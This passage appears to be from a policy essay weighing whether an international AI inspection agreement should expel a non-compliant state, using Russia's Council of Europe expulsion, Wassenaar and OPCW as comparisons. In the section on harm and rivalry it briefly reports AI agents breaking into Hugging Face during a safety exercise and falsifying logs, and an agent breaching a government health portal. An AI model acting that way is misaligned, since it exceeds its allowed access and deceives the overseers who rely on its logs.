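A simple sum can show how much the size of the lost member matters. Give each member a weight for how much its conduct matters, and a compliance rate for the share of its obligations that it fulfils. Expelling a state removes its weight multiplied by its compliance. The possible gain is that the remaining members take the rules more seriously. Expulsion breaks even when:

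rise in the others' compliance = (lost member's weight × its compliance) ÷ the others' weight

The inputs below are illustrative assumptions. The weights for the Council of Europe are populations, rounded to 145 million for Russia and 680 million for the other members. The weights for an AI agreement are shares of frontier computing power, meaning the advanced chips that developers use to build and run the most capable models.

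| Lost member | Its weight | The others' weight | Its compliance if it stays | Rise the others need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 145 million people | 680 million people | 10% | 2 percentage points |
| Russia | 145 million people | 680 million people | 50% | 11 percentage points |
| Host of a major AI developer | 40% of computing power | 60% of computing power | 10% | 7 percentage points |
| Host of a major AI developer | 40% of computing power | 60% of computing power | 50% | 33 percentage points |

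Russia carried out about 10% of recent leading judgments and 41% of all judgments, and the two rates for Russia roughly span that range. At the lower rate, a small improvement elsewhere would have made up for losing Russia, though even that is hard to demonstrate.

The 40% share is a round number for a state with a very large AI industry. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, but that estimate counts all data centres, including many that play no part in building frontier models.

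A rise of 33 points may be impossible. If the remaining members already fulfil 80% of their obligations, they can improve by at most 20 points. In that case, their improvement cannot make up for the compliance lost by expelling a state that complies at 50% if that state has more than about 29% of the total weight. Russia had about 18% of the weight by population. An AI agreement could easily have a member above the 29% threshold, because frontier computing power is much more concentrated than population.

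The figures in the table are for a state whose compliance falls to zero after it leaves, but some good practice may survive, as Russia's compensation laws did. A developer may also keep testing its models because its own country's law requires it or because accidents would drive away customers. If compliance fell only from 50% to 30%, the others would need to improve by 13 percentage points instead of 33.

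The compliance rate should also be a forecast of how often the state would comply if it stayed. Russia's record up to 2021 is probably too favourable, since the war might have lowered its compliance even without the expulsion. The other members of an AI agreement would have to make a similar guess about a government that had just broken its promises.

### Harm, rivalry and future models

Adding up members' compliance implies that gains in one country can offset losses in another. That is questionable for human rights, because better treatment of prisoners in Denmark does nothing for a prisoner in Russia. It is even less suitable for AI, where one badly supervised model might cause damage that good supervision elsewhere could not prevent.

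Some of that damage could fall on the members that voted for expulsion. A badly supervised AI system could harm people in other countries, whereas Russia's exit did not reduce a Norwegian's rights against Norway. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's models, falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

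Many of the people at risk would have no vote on the expulsion. Okolo and Raji note that the main Western-led frameworks for AI are advancing without most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, even though people there often depend on foreign companies' AI systems. Like Russians in 2022, they could lose a safeguard because of a dispute between governments.

Rivalry could also make the remaining members comply less. Russia's departure gave the French government no reason to treat its own prisoners worse. But if a leading AI developer no longer had to delay a release for outside tests, its competitors might ask their governments for the same freedom. Similarly, McGuire said that any cooperation between the United States and China is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If expulsion set off a race, it would reduce compliance among the remaining members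 as well as end inspections of the expelled one.

Another difference is that residual jurisdiction would be less useful for AI. A court's finding about torture in 2015 is just as true ten years later. An AI agreement could likewise preserve the right to examine models that a developer built before its state left, but models built afterwards might be more dangerous. Outsiders could still test models the developer released publicly, but they would know much less about models it used only internally, or about how well it protected them from theft.

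All of this counts against expulsion only if the state really allows inspections. A government that cheats may gain a great deal from staying, because it can help write the rules, learn how the others test their models, and perhaps read their confidential incident reports. Triolo told VOA that the incident channel between the United States and China would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information, and a larger agreement would have more such information to protect.

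Cheating would also falsely reassure the other members, who might hold back their own developers because they believed a competitor was doing the same. If inspectors saw only the models the government wanted them to see, membership could be worse than no membership, because it would conceal the danger. As in the first Greek investigation, obstruction would itself be a warning sign. AI inspectors could report which sites and models they had asked to see and which requests the government had refused, but they would still miss a laboratory they did not know about.

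### What Russia could block by staying

A hostile member that stays in a group can also block its decisions, as the Wassenaar Arrangement shows. Governments use the arrangement to coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, and it makes decisions by consensus. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* recounts that in January 2024 the EU's executive referred to reports that Russia had blocked new controls on emerging technologies. Those controls could not go onto the EU's own control list, because that list largely followed decisions of Wassenaar and similar bodies.

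The EU governments therefore made their own commitments outside the arrangement. They confirmed the first set on 23 May 2025, sixteen months after the executive described the problem. The EU then began to control items including quantum computers and very powerful chips without Russia's agreement. The governments accepted further commitments in April 2026, and the latest controls took effect on 20 November. These cover less powerful data centre chips if they fit enough computing power into a small area. They also cover more of the equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuits onto chips.

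The EU's sanctions ban the export to Russia of anything on the EU's control list, so the new entries automatically extended that ban. Russia had been able to delay the controls, but it could not stop the EU from adopting them and applying them to Russia.

The consensus rule has not stopped all work in the export-control bodies. The same EU update includes changes they had agreed on, though many of these changes relaxed older limits, such as those on industrial lasers and rechargeable batteries. A member's veto may therefore do little harm to routine technical revisions but hold up rules on new technology. Such delays would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, which would need to revise its rules often.

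The EU's solution would also work less well for inspections. European governments could act without Russia because the exports they wanted to control were their own. If the host of a leading AI developer blocked a new testing rule, the other members could adopt it among themselves, but they could not apply it inside that developer's laboratories. They could only put pressure on the developer, for example by banning sales of its untested models in their countries.

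An AI agreement could reduce the problem by making most decisions by majority vote, as the Council of Europe does when it suspends a member. But governments with large AI industries would probably demand a veto before joining. A compromise would be to require consensus to add new obligations and a majority to decide whether a member had broken existing ones.

### Suspending votes and keeping inspections

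Members of an AI agreement could also take away a state's influence but keep its duties in place. The Council of Europe did this to Russia for three weeks in 2022, before expelling it. An AI agreement could suspend a state's vote and its access to other members' confidential reports while inspectors continued to visit its developers. This is only a design idea, since no AI body has such a rule.

Governments have done something similar with Russia in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban on those weapons. Interfax-Ukraine reports that Russia has failed four times in a row to win a seat on the organisation's Executive Council. In the latest vote, Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that a state that systematically violates the ban cannot oversee compliance with it. The other governments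 needed no special procedure to keep Russia off the council, since they could vote for other candidates, and Russia is still bound by the treaty.

The main weakness of suspension is that the state may leave. Greece withdrew to avoid it, and Russia stopped sending a delegation to the Assembly after losing its voting rights there. A government that has lost its vote will keep accepting inspections only if leaving would be worse for it.

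An AI agreement could give members a reason to stay by offering benefits they would not want to lose. It might reserve exports of advanced chips for states that accept inspections, or guarantee their companies access to other members' markets. The EU's new chip controls show that governments can restrict such exports. The threat of losing access to chips would be most effective against a state that imports them and least effective against one that controls much of the supply. Organisations also tend to spare powerful states, so the state hosting the largest developer would have reason to doubt that other members would carry out the threat.

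A long notice period would give the other members more time. An AI agreement could require a departing state to accept inspections for a year or two, instead of the six months that applied to Russia. The government might refuse, as Russia refused to answer the Court. But refusing would clearly breach the agreement, and the other members could respond with measures they had agreed in advance.

The drafters could also put the inspection duties in a separate treaty that does not end when a state loses its seat, much as Mantilla Blanco wanted for the Convention. The European treaty on prison inspections shows the limits of this approach, because Russia stayed in it after the expulsion but stopped allowing visits. A separate treaty would still preserve the inspectors' legal right to enter, which would help if a later government wanted to cooperate.

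The grounds for expulsion may matter more than any of these arrangements. If members could expel a state only for refusing inspections, they would lose very little, because the inspections would already have stopped. They lose the most when they expel a state for something else while it still allows inspections. Russia's expulsion over Ukraine was partly like this, because the Court was still getting money for many ordinary applicants.

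A narrow rule would be hard to follow in a crisis. If a member invaded its neighbour, the other governments would face strong pressure to exclude it, even if AI inspectors were still visiting its laboratories. The Council of Europe could hardly have resisted that pressure, since its purpose is to defend peace and human rights. An agreement that had never required shared values could resist it more easily. It could admit any state, as WAICO does, but require every member to accept the same inspections.

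If expulsion became unavoidable, the members could at least keep a channel open for reporting accidents. Triolo thought the channel between the United States and China could remain useful when relations were tense. Through such a channel, the others could learn that a developer's system was already causing harm, though not what the developer was building.
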